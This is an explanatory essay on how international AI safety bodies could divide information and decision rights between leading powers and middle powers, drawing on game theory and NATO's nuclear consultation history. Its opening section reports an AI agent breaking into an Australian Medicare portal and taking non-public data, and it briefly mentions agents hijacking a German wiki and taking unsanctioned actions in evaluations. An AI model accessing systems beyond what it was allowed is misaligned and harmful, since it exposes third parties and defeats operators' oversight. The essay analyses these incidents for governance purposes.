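# International bodies for AI safety cooperation among states of unequal power

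## States of unequal power and the bodies they form

International bodies for AI safety are the organisations, treaty arrangements and regular meetings through which governments work together to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Their actual and likely members differ enormously in power. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but these systems can harm any country. Other governments therefore want a say in what the developers do, and the US and Chinese governments need a reason to give them one. Much depends on how a body divides information and decisions among its members.

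### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent hacked an Australian government website, in what may be the first known case of its kind. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was running this agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to access non-public data held by one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

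OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its address for public tip-offs. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon during a routine inbox check and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it from New York on 24 September, Australian time, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

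The notice came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted more facts first. He also agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia's deputy prime minister heard nothing about the breach even when meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Kwon said Altman did not yet know about it.

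Australia could demand very little. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to notify (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Less than a year earlier, the government had dropped its plans for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and set up a safety institute that could advise but had no statutory powers (IDM, *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*). Parliament could hold hearings, but Altman declined to attend and sent Kwon, who apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The government could also investigate its own systems, complain to Altman, and legislate for future incidents.

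Australia chose to legislate. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator able to impose "significant penalties", with a bill to follow in 2027, according to Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review's own recommendation was weaker, advising only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia has some bargaining power because both companies are waiting for clearance of large data centres there. In October the parliamentary committee advised the government to use that power by making early access for security agencies a condition of training new models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent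 safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The European Union was better placed, because its AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Union's AI Office. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked but, according to Fortune (2026), would not say when the report had arrived. The United States, where OpenAI is based, imposed no such general duty, so even if Australia and the United States had agreed years ago to exchange incident reports, Australia would probably have received nothing in August.

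Australia needs help from other states to apply its domestic law to an AI laboratory in California. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the Australian committee's final report, which proposes evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. For companies that train their models abroad, the committee suggests that the network of national AI safety institutes could do the checking.

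### Who builds frontier AI, and who does not

A leading power is a state whose firms or agencies build frontier AI. At the end of 2026 there are two, the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its threshold, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, comes from a 2025 Californian law. As of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered in any of the paper's twenty jurisdictions, one of which is the whole European Union, had trained a model on that scale, according to published estimates. France and Canada come closest, with Mistral AI and Cohere respectively training and releasing general-purpose models below the threshold.

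Computing power is a large part of the difference between states, and hosting data centres does not close the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main buyers of capacity in the data centres planned for Australia. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* says the country still lacks the public computing its researchers need, and proposes paying for more with a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, let a government use AI on its own terms but give it no influence over what the leading developers train next.

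The inequality extends to law. Across the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues find that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Expertise does not make up for the lack of binding law. Britain's AI Security Institute has an international reputation for testing models, but it depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily. A parliamentary committee complained about this in a report summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

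States in this position are often called middle powers, though scholars have never agreed on a definition. In international relations, some classify states by material and military strength, others by regional influence, by conduct in multilateral institutions, or by how their diplomats describe them, and these criteria produce different lists. Writers on AI have tended to mean the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They define a middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, a regulator or a regional example. This definition is awkward because one sufficiently large training run by Mistral would remove France from the category while changing little else about the country.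 For comparing international bodies, it is enough to define a middle power as a state with real resources that is not a leading power. In AI, that usually does mean an advanced economy.

Within an international body, a junior member is a state much weaker than the leading member or members in the field the body covers. The term is relative, so a state may be junior in building models but strong in supplying the machines that make chips.

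### What states might do together

Proposals for cooperation on AI safety range from writing a report to letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory. The table lists the main tasks in rough order of how demanding they are for members, especially the leading powers.

| Task | What members would do | What they would have to decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessments | Publish a common account of what AI systems can do and what harm they could cause | Who writes it and how often |
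| Incident notices | Tell one another when a system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | What counts as an incident, and how fast to report it |
| Common tests | Run the same evaluations and accept one another's results | The methods, and later changes to them |
| Release standards | Hold a model back until it meets certain conditions | The conditions, and whether a given model meets them |
| Limits on training | Keep training runs below a ceiling, or pause them | The ceiling, the exceptions and the date of any change |
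| Inspection | Let outsiders check sites, computers and records | Who may inspect, where, and what follows from a bad finding |

Once members have set the terms, shared assessments and incident notices require only information. Members do not have to agree on how to respond, and a state that dislikes a report can ignore it. These tasks are therefore easy to accept, but the information is not easy to get because most of it belongs to companies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies, discusses the common suggestion of an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. One objection is that digital technology researchers often cannot see the data they would need. Another is that the climate panel followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments, whereas AI experts still disagree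 about some of the basic risks.

California's law and the EU's AI Act also use different categories of harm for incident notices, so the same event might require a report under one and not the other. OpenAI said in September that its industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour of models (quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

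Common tests fall between sharing information and making joint judgements. Two institutes can run the same evaluation without a vote. In July 2026 Britain's institute disclosed nineteen occasions, over ten evaluation runs, on which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. That count is information, but deciding whether it is too high for the model to go on sale requires judgement. If several states want to endorse the same judgement, they need a procedure for reaching it.

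Release standards, training limits, and inspections all need collective decisions, and they burden members very unequally. A training limit restricts only states that host developers able to reach it, so junior members could vote for one while giving up almost nothing. A release is also hard to undo, because nobody can reliably recall a widely copied model. Inspections provide information, as incident notices do, but the inspected party doesn't choose what to disclose. Inspection therefore comes last, although a training limit might achieve little without it because each leading power would have to take the other's word that it was complying.

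### The parts of a body and the rights of its members

Most formal international organisations have the same few organs. An assembly of all the members meets, perhaps once a year, to settle general policy and the budget. A smaller council meets more often and directs the work between assemblies. A secretariat of permanent staff prepares meetings, keeps records and passes on messages. Many organisations also have a technical body of experts or inspectors, who establish facts and leave the political decisions to states. Not every arrangement has all of these. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations such as the World Health Organization from small secretariats that serve a single treaty, and from informal groups such as the G7, which have members and meetings but little administrative structure. Which organ holds a given power matters a good deal to a junior member,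 because a vote in the assembly is a poor substitute for a seat on the council if the council makes the decisions about AI models.

Suppose a company in a leading power plans to release a model on 1 March, and a member of a ten-state body proposes delaying the release by ninety days.

If the other members have only a right to be informed, the leading power need only tell them the release date and perhaps send the test results. If they have a right to be heard, it must also give them time to object and receive their objections before it acts. Notice sent on the last day of February would therefore satisfy only the right to be informed. Consultation combines both duties but does not oblige the leading power to follow the advice, so even after careful consultation it can still release the model on 1 March.

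If each of the ten states instead has one vote and a proposal needs six, the delay can pass even if the leading power opposes it. A single junior member still has modest influence, since its vote decides the outcome only when exactly five of the other nine are in favour.

A veto lets one member block a decision that all the others support. Its usefulness depends on the default rule, which determines what happens until the body makes a decision. If companies may release models unless the body orders a delay, the leading power can use its veto to protect its company, but a junior member with the same veto can only help block the delay. If companies need the body's permission to release a model, any member with a veto can keep the model off the market indefinitely, so the same formal right gives even the weakest member leverage over the strongest.

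A decision right is a member's formal power to help make or block a decision. It is separate from legal force, which concerns whether anybody has to obey the result. Members of the United Nations General Assembly vote, but most of their resolutions are only recommendations. Similarly, a body might vote ten to nil for the ninety-day delay and leave the company free to ignore it. A treaty can also make consultation a binding duty without giving the junior members any decision right.

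Even a binding decision would directly bind only states, so the government concerned would still need power over the company. Many governments lack it. No one in Britain currently has the authority to delay or prohibit the deployment of a model, which is why the British parliamentary committee wants a new regulator that does. Anton Leicht, a writer on middle powers whose case Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. If he is right, the legal form of a decision to delay matters less than whether the American government would rather comply than withdraw.

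A form of body therefore sustains cooperation only if both the leading and the junior members stay in and their conduct changes because of it. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A body that requires nothing of its members can keep them all for decades, and a strict one may change a leading power's behaviour for a year before that power leaves. Membership is public record, but changes in conduct are harder to establish because one has to know what the members would have done anyway. At the October hearing, OpenAI told Australia that it would notify affected parties immediately from then on, a promise made outside any treaty or international body. If a future body for incident notices claims faster warnings as its achievement, it will have to show that they are faster than those OpenAI had already promised.

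## Why strong and weak states would both stay in

No authority can make a state honour a promise about AI, so an agreement between leading powers and junior members has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party prefers to keep it. Each state must do better inside the body than outside, or it will stay away or leave. It must also prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it once and living with the consequences. A government can meet the first condition but not the second if, for example, it gladly belongs to a body that caps training runs and benefits from the other members' restraint, while its own laboratories secretly exceed the cap.

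### Keeping a bargain that nobody enforces

Game theorists usually study the temptation to cheat by assuming that the same states face the same choice repeatedly, say once a year. Let c be a state's payoff in a year when everybody cooperates. If the state breaks the bargain while the others keep it, it gets a larger payoff, d, that year. The others then stop cooperating for good, and from the next year on the state gets only o, its outside option. Let δ (delta) be the weight the state puts on the future. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next year is worth nine tenths of the same payoff now.

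Cooperating for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Breaking the bargain now is worth d + δo/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays as long as c/(1 − δ) is at least as large as d + δo/(1 − δ), and some rearranging turns this into

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − o).

The numerator is what the state gains by cheating for a year, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops once the others respond. The condition for joining is that c exceeds o. If c falls to o, the fraction equals 1 and no amount of patience will sustain the bargain.

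In an invented example, a leading power and a junior member each get a payoff of 6 a year from cooperating and 8 in a year of cheating. If the bargain collapses, the leader gets 5, because it can build and test AI systems by itself, while the junior gets only 1. If the leader keeps more of the decision rights, its payoff from cooperating rises to 7 and the junior's falls to 5.

| Situation | State | c | d | o | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
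|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decision rights | Leader | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Equal decision rights | Junior | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Leader keeps more rights | Leader | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Leader keeps more rights | Junior | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Leader keeps more rights, and a breach would give it a decisive AI lead | Leader | 7 | 20 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Leader keeps more rights, and the junior could join a rival body | Junior | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0.75 |

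The bargain lasts only if both states are patient enough, so the higher of their two thresholds is the one that matters. That is the leader's 0.67 under equal rights and the junior's 0.43 under unequal rights. If both states weigh the future at 0.5, the bargain survives only under unequal rights, because under equal rights the leader would cheat. The junior then gets 5 a year instead of 1, though it may find the unequal terms unfair.

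Inequality helps only up to a point. The two states share 12 points in either version, and the split that is easiest to sustain gives 6.8 to the leader and 5.2 to the junior, with both thresholds at 0.40. If the leader's share rises above 6.8, the junior becomes more likely than the leader to cheat, and each further increase makes the bargain more fragile.

The junior's 5 is also optimistic. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) finds that when only some members of a bargaining committee hold a veto, those without one get none of the gains from the committee's decisions. A junior member in that position would get 1 inside the body, the same as outside, and would cheat whenever it would gain by doing so. A leader therefore has a reason to leave the junior some of the gains if it needs the junior's compliance, but not if it needs only the junior's signature.

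A junior member is also harder to keep when it has better alternatives. In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) write in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that the proposal would admit any sovereign state without a test of its values and would concentrate on development. If such a body raised the junior's outside option from 1 to 4, its threshold under the unequal bargain would rise from 0.43 to 0.75, and the leader might have to offer better terms. In June 2026 WAICO was still a limited alternative. Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for formal structure because it had no specified budget or voting rules.

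### When repetition stops helping

If one breach would give the leader a decisive lead in AI, worth 20 instead of 8, the leader's threshold under the unequal bargain rises from 0.33 to 0.87. A very patient government could still meet that, but δ also includes the chance that the relationship lasts long enough for anybody to punish a breach. If a government values next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's, and there is a one in ten chance each year that an election or a new technology will end the arrangement whatever the government does, its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. This is below the threshold, so the government cheats.

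The calculation still assumes that the leader falls back to 5 the year after, but a lasting lead would change that too. If the leader expected at least 7 a year after the collapse, as much as it gets by cooperating, it would leave at any δ below 1. A known end date has a similar effect. Nobody can punish a breach in the last year, so both states expect cheating then, which leaves them nothing to protect in the year before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether an AI lead would last. If rivals could catch up in a year or two, the gain from a breach would be large but temporary, and the threat of retaliation would still have some deterrent effect.

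Secrecy also makes cheating more attractive. If a breach stays hidden for three years, the cheating state collects d three times before anyone responds, and δ³ rather than δ has to reach the threshold. The leader's minimum δ then rises from 0.33 to 0.69, or from 0.87 to 0.95. Earlier detection can therefore keep states in a bargain even if the penalty stays the same.

Repeated interaction can also fail to sustain cooperation when no state expects a decisive advantage. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, even permanent punishment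 sustains a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. The exact figure depends on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern matters for AI because a strict limit on training would tempt a leading power to cheat far more than a duty to report incidents would.

### Why strong states accept limits and weak states accept less

The arithmetic takes the payoffs as given, so it doesn't show why a leader would give a junior member 5 when it could press for less. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gave one answer in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars. A state that has just won such a war has more power than it is likely to have later, and weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The winner makes its restraint believable by joining institutions that limit its use of power and give weaker states a say. In return, they accept an order that will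 keep serving the winner after its advantage shrinks.

Ikenberry's strongest example is the United States after 1945. It tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and new economic institutions when it could have dictated much harsher terms. The settlement of 1919 went worse because the US Senate kept the country out of the League of Nations, which President Woodrow Wilson had championed.

Ikenberry's argument is weaker for AI. Restraint of this kind protects a leading state's interests if it later declines, so a government that expects its AI lead to widen has little reason to accept it. He also holds that democracies can bind themselves more credibly, because foreigners can observe and lobby an open political system. By that reasoning, China would find it harder to make credible commitments because it is not a democracy.

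Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) gives a less benign explanation of why weak states join. Powerful states can sometimes go ahead without the others, which removes the option the others liked best, keeping things as they were. Once the United States and Canada had agreed on free trade in 1988, Mexico had to compete with Canadian exporters who had better access to the American market. On Gruber's account, joining the North American Free Trade Agreement was better for Mexico than staying out, even if its leaders would have preferred the world before 1988. However, the Mexican government itself asked for a trade agreement, partly to make its market reforms hard to reverse. Mexico would have joined under either explanation, so its membership doesn't show which is right.

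Gruber's mechanism also explains joining better than compliance. If the junior member in the example gets 3 when no body exists, but 1 once the others have formed one without it, it will accept terms worth only 2. But if cheating still yields 8, it will keep to those terms only if its δ is at least 0.86. A leading power could use access to its models or chips to recruit members in this way, but might then find that they evade any duty it cannot check.

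A leader's own outside option gives it bargaining power. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models negotiations between a superpower and other states that hold vetoes, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council do. Because the superpower can act alone or with an ally, it gets agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though usually not on its ideal terms.

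An invented example shows how this can happen. Policies run from 0, doing nothing, to 10, which the superpower wants. Another veto holder likes 3 best. If its veto means nothing happens, it will accept anything up to 6, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. Now suppose the superpower can get 10 by acting alone, but doing so is only as good for it as an agreed policy of 7. Both states prefer 8 to the superpower acting alone, so they can agree on 8. If the veto holder wrongly believes the superpower is bluffing, it refuses, the superpower acts alone, and both end up worse off. Voeten likewise finds that doubt about the option of acting alone can lead to unilateral action that every party would rather have avoided.

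Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied this reasoning to Syria. After the United States threatened air strikes without the Council's authorisation, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons and to take that plan to the Council. The Iraq war fits this reasoning less well. By early 2003 few governments doubted that the United States would invade, yet France and Russia still refused to authorise the war, and the United States invaded anyway.

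A superpower that can act alone may still gain from seeking an international body's approval. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that working through a body with varied members informs foreign leaders and publics about the superpower's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy, and that this wins it support. Approval is informative only if the members could have refused it. A leading power that wanted others to believe its AI models were safe would have a similar reason to accept a body it did not control, at least for assessing those models.

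A leading state with a good alternative to an agreement gets terms closer to what it wants. Once the agreement is in place, that state also has less to lose by breaking it, because it can fall back on the alternative.

Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains how such a leader may stay in anyway. Stone argues that international organisations run on two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. In ordinary times members follow the formal rules, which give the leading state less influence than its power would justify. When the leading state's vital interests are at stake, it takes informal control, and the other members tolerate this as long as it happens rarely. Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. He found that the IMF enforced its conditions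 less strictly on borrowers that mattered to the United States.

As a rough illustration, suppose the junior member gets 5 in ordinary years and nothing in years when the leader overrides the rules. The δ it needs to keep complying in ordinary years rises only from 0.43 to 0.46 if overrides happen one year in ten, but to 0.67 if they happen every other year. So a body can survive occasional overrides, which also spare the leader from choosing between the rules and a prize of 20. Stone's account fits the IMF record better than a strict reading of Ikenberry, since the United States did not simply submit to the rules it had helped to write. That account is discouraging for AI if Washington counts its own AI development among those vital interests, as Leicht believes. The leader might then treat every important model release as an exception.

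### Voting when members can ignore the result

Decision rights matter only if the losers of a vote comply. Most theories of voting assume that someone can make them comply, but Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, do not. In their model, members vote on a series of proposals, and after each vote every member decides whether to take part in the common action. The action brings each member a benefit, B, but only if all of them take part, as when a single country with lax rules would undo a common standard. The burden of taking part is smaller than B for some members and larger for others, and each member knows its own burden but not the others'.

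Another invented case has ten members, each with a benefit of 1. Members in favour of a proposal have a cost of 0.8, so they gain 0.2 by acting. Opponents have a cost of 1.4, so they lose 0.4. With seven in favour, the group gains 0.2 in total, and with six it loses 0.4, so the best rule would require seven votes. In general, the best quota is N(θ<sub>H</sub> − B)/(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>), rounded up, where N is the number of members, B is the benefit to each, and θ<sub>H</sub> and θ<sub>L</sub> are the high and low costs.

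An outvoted member can save 0.4 by refusing to act, so it complies only if the organisation's future value to it is greater than that. If each state favours a proposal four times out of five, independently of the others, the seven-vote rule is worth about four times as much to members as unanimity, but they comply with it only if δ is at least 0.82. They comply with unanimity at any δ, because it never requires a state to act against its own interest.

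Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule members will obey switches sharply at a critical value of δ, from unanimity below it to the ideal majority above it. A compromise such as requiring nine votes out of ten doesn't help, because an outvoted member is just as tempted to defect whether it has one ally or three. Majority rule is easier to sustain if governments are stable, the organisation takes decisions often, members tend to agree, and the winners can pay the losers. An organisation may also do best with majority votes on technical questions and unanimity on sensitive ones.

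Some of this matches how existing organisations work. The European Union decides most matters by majority but requires unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of members. The model also implies that organisations that require unanimity tend to be smaller. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal note that relies partly on conversations with language models, reports that in Blake and Payton's dataset of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity. This fits the model, although a simpler explanation is that small groups find it easier to agree.

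Maggi and Morelli assume that members choose the voting rule before they know which side of future questions they will be on. This is the main difficulty in applying their model to AI, because the United States and China already know that a limit on training would restrict them and hardly anyone else. Maggi and Morelli show that when members are equal, rules that treat everyone alike are the easiest to sustain. In their conclusion, they suggest that states with more to fall back on are harder to punish, so for middling values of δ the best arrangement may give a veto to the powerful members alone. They offer this as a first intuition and do not prove it, but it agrees with the example above, where the leader was more likely to comply when it kept more decision rights.

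States also have to agree on rules before they can follow them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at cooperation begins with bargaining over terms, because many possible agreements would be better than none and states rank them differently. When states give more weight to the future (a higher δ), an agreement is easier to enforce but may take longer to reach, because states that expect to live with the terms for decades have more reason to hold out for good ones. Governments negotiating about AI might agree sooner on voting rules that expire or come up for review, though the shorter horizon would weaken the incentive to comply.

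### Whether membership changes conduct

A body could meet both conditions and have every state comply. Downs and colleagues argue that such compliance may show very little, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign those that require what they would have done anyway. They compare these states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces. For them, the important measure is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

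Their main examples are arms treaties. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and allowed more missiles on submarines. The 1979 SALT II treaty left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent by 1985. They say the same of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since most of the cuts came before countries had ratified it. Enforcement grew where cooperation deepened, as in world trade. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object, whereas the offending country could veto it under the earlier trade agreement.

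Downs and colleagues wrote against a group of scholars they call the managerial school, which includes Abram and Antonia Chayes. The Chayeses argue that most treaty breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or events outside a government's control, so governments should respond with clearer rules, practical help and openness, and seldom with punishment. Some states do cheat deliberately. After the main sea powers negotiated a naval treaty in Washington in the early 1920s, Japan and Italy built cruisers 20 per cent larger than they had announced. But vagueness is a real problem for AI, as OpenAI's complaint about reporting standards showed.

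Shallow agreements can deepen over time. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out the main ozone-damaging chemicals altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so its later success does not show that cooperation can deepen without penalties.

A duty can also be useful without being demanding. Downs and colleagues accept that small commitments may bring large benefits, and doubt only that they are a model for more demanding ones. An earlier warning of the Medicare breach, for example, would have placed little burden on OpenAI. Some failures of this kind come more from slow procedures than from a wish to exploit others, and a reporting duty with a deadline could correct them without much punishment.

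Evidence from other fields tends to support Downs and colleagues on the harder tasks. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance often missed their aims, and that enforcement was the main feature negotiators could change to make treaties more effective. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* is more hopeful and points to various mechanisms that have secured compliance even with non-binding rules. Yet it also describes a health reporting system that relies mostly on voluntary reviews and on governments' own reports, which they can manipulate.

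A limit on the size of training runs would raise the same problem. If states set it just above the largest run any developer had planned, every developer would comply without changing its plans. A limit well below that would change a great deal, but it would hold only if the leading powers feared the consequences of a breach, and in the example the leader keeps 5 of its 7 points even after everyone else stops cooperating.

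## Consultation without decision rights

A leading power that promises only to consult junior members keeps every decision for itself, so it can grant consultation more easily than any other form of participation. NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, has relied on such a promise since the 1960s for nuclear weapons, the field where its members are least equal. The promise has had some influence on NATO's peacetime planning, but nobody knows whether it would be kept in an emergency.

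### What counts as consultation

A government that consults another state about an action has to explain its plan before deciding, leave enough time for an answer, and take the answer into account. It may then act against the advice. Other arrangements can look similar from outside but give the junior member less or more influence.

| Arrangement | What the leader owes the junior member | If the junior member objects |
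|---|---|---|
| Notification | News of a decision, before or after acting on it | Nothing need change |
| Consultation | An explanation and a hearing while the leader is still undecided | The leader may go ahead |
| Negotiation | A search for terms that both can accept | The leader offers something in return, or gives up on a deal |
| Consent | A request for agreement | The leader may not act |

Governments are often tempted to present notification as consultation. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, and his colleagues from Norway and Italy tried to rule this out in a 1956 report for NATO. In their view, consultation meant that allies discussed a problem "before national positions become fixed". A government was not consulting if it told its allies about a decision it had already taken, or merely asked them to support it. At best the allies would decide together, and at the least no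 member would act without knowing what the others thought.

Britain and France invaded Egypt without consulting the alliance after the three ministers had drafted their report but before they presented it. NATO's members approved the report that December, but Britain's foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that emergencies might arise in which consultation would be "obviously impossible" (Hansard's *Council Meeting*). American promises about nuclear weapons usually included a similar exception.

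Junior members can also make consultation pointless by saying nothing. When the United States and Britain told their allies in 1958 that they intended to intervene in Lebanon and Jordan, several expressed no opinion, according to *Non-Military Cooperation*. A silent government is harder to blame if things go wrong. In *No Annihilation Without Representation* (2022), a history of how NATO would have decided to use nuclear weapons, Jeffrey Michaels describes similar worries in the Danish government of the mid-1950s, which feared that if voters learned Denmark had a say over the use of nuclear weapons, they would press it to prevent that use.

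An internal study by NATO (1963) found that the alliance had settled its principles of consultation very early and had hardly changed them since. Practice still fell short of these principles because, according to the study, a great deal depended on "the will of governments to consult".

### How a hearing can change a decision

A junior member without a vote can still gain from learning of a plan early. It can protect itself, as Australia could have done weeks sooner in the Medicare portal case, and it can object while the leader can still change course without embarrassment. Michaels writes that West Germany sought this kind of warning in 1967, when it asked Washington for immediate notice of any request by NATO's commander for permission to use nuclear weapons on or from German soil.

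Influence over plans may matter more than influence during a crisis, when leaders mostly choose among options that their officials have already prepared. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made a similar point to NATO's ministers in April 1954. He said there might be no time to consult once a war had begun, so the allies should try to reach an understanding beforehand about what to do in various circumstances.

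A government that has to explain its plans may also drop one it cannot defend. But people who must give reasons also learn to make them persuasive. NATO's commanders had to make a strong case to the political authorities for using nuclear weapons, and they practised this in exercises. A participant in a 1968 exercise noticed how much effort went into making the military situation look desperate enough for leaders to approve. Having to give reasons is a better check when the listeners can verify the facts.

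Regular meetings also help junior members discover that they agree. A leader will find it harder to ignore a dozen allies with the same complaint than one. In 1968, NATO asked its members how nuclear consultation should work. The United States did not answer, but all the others largely agreed on several principles.

All these effects depend on the leader wanting something from the others. President Dwight Eisenhower accepted that the United States could not completely ignore British views on the use of British bases if it expected Britain to fight beside it. He added that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor would be different, because the United States would have to act immediately.

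### NATO's Nuclear Planning Group

The first American nuclear warheads reached Europe in September 1954 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Earlier that year, Dulles had announced that the United States would rely on its capacity to retaliate instantly, at places "of our own choosing". Pearson wondered whether "our" included America's allies and proposed a slogan, "No annihilation without consultation".

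European governments feared that the United States might start a nuclear war on their territory, but they also feared that it might abandon them to save its own cities. The fear of abandonment grew after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and seemed likely to soon have missiles that could reach America. If every ally had held a veto, Europe would have had some protection against a reckless president, but the Soviet Union might have doubted that NATO could ever agree to use its weapons. West German officials wanted a say, but they also wanted a quick decision, because delay could mean widespread destruction inside Germany.

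For several years the allies looked for a solution in shared ownership. The best-known proposal, the Multilateral Force, was for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. If the United States kept a veto over the order to fire, the allies would still depend on it, but if it gave up the veto, other governments could take it into a nuclear war. The strategist Klaus Knorr suggested in 1963 that five members should decide by majority in wartime, which would have allowed three states without nuclear weapons to outvote the two that had them. Michaels finds that the allies never settled how to override an American veto. By the mid-1960s they had given up on shared ownership and turned to consultation.

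The NATO allies had already taken a first step at a meeting in Athens in May 1962. In the Athens guidelines, they acknowledged that their chances to consult would be "extremely limited" if the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons. After a large conventional attack, they expected to consult. If the attack was smaller or more ambiguous but conventional forces still could not stop it, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in NATO's council. The allies therefore made the firmest promise to consult for the situation in which they would probably have the most time.

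The guidelines did not set out a procedure. When somebody at a 1966 exercise asked NATO's commander, General Lyman Lemnitzer, what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, he said he put them on the Secretary General's desk.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed a committee on nuclear planning in May 1965. Ten defence ministers met that November, and five of them, from the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey, spent much of 1966 working out how allies could take part. In December NATO approved a policy committee open to all members and, beneath it, a Nuclear Planning Group of seven members to do the detailed work. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, while other members took turns in the remaining three. The rotation ended in 1979, and every NATO member except France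 now belongs to the group.

Junior members led some of the sessions at the first meeting, in Washington in April 1967. The Turkish minister led one on nuclear demolition charges, and the West German minister led one on the role of countries that host nuclear weapons. McNamara led the discussion of long-range nuclear forces and reported on his government's arms talks with the Soviet Union (the press releases are in NATO's *50th Anniversary of the First Meeting of the NPG*).

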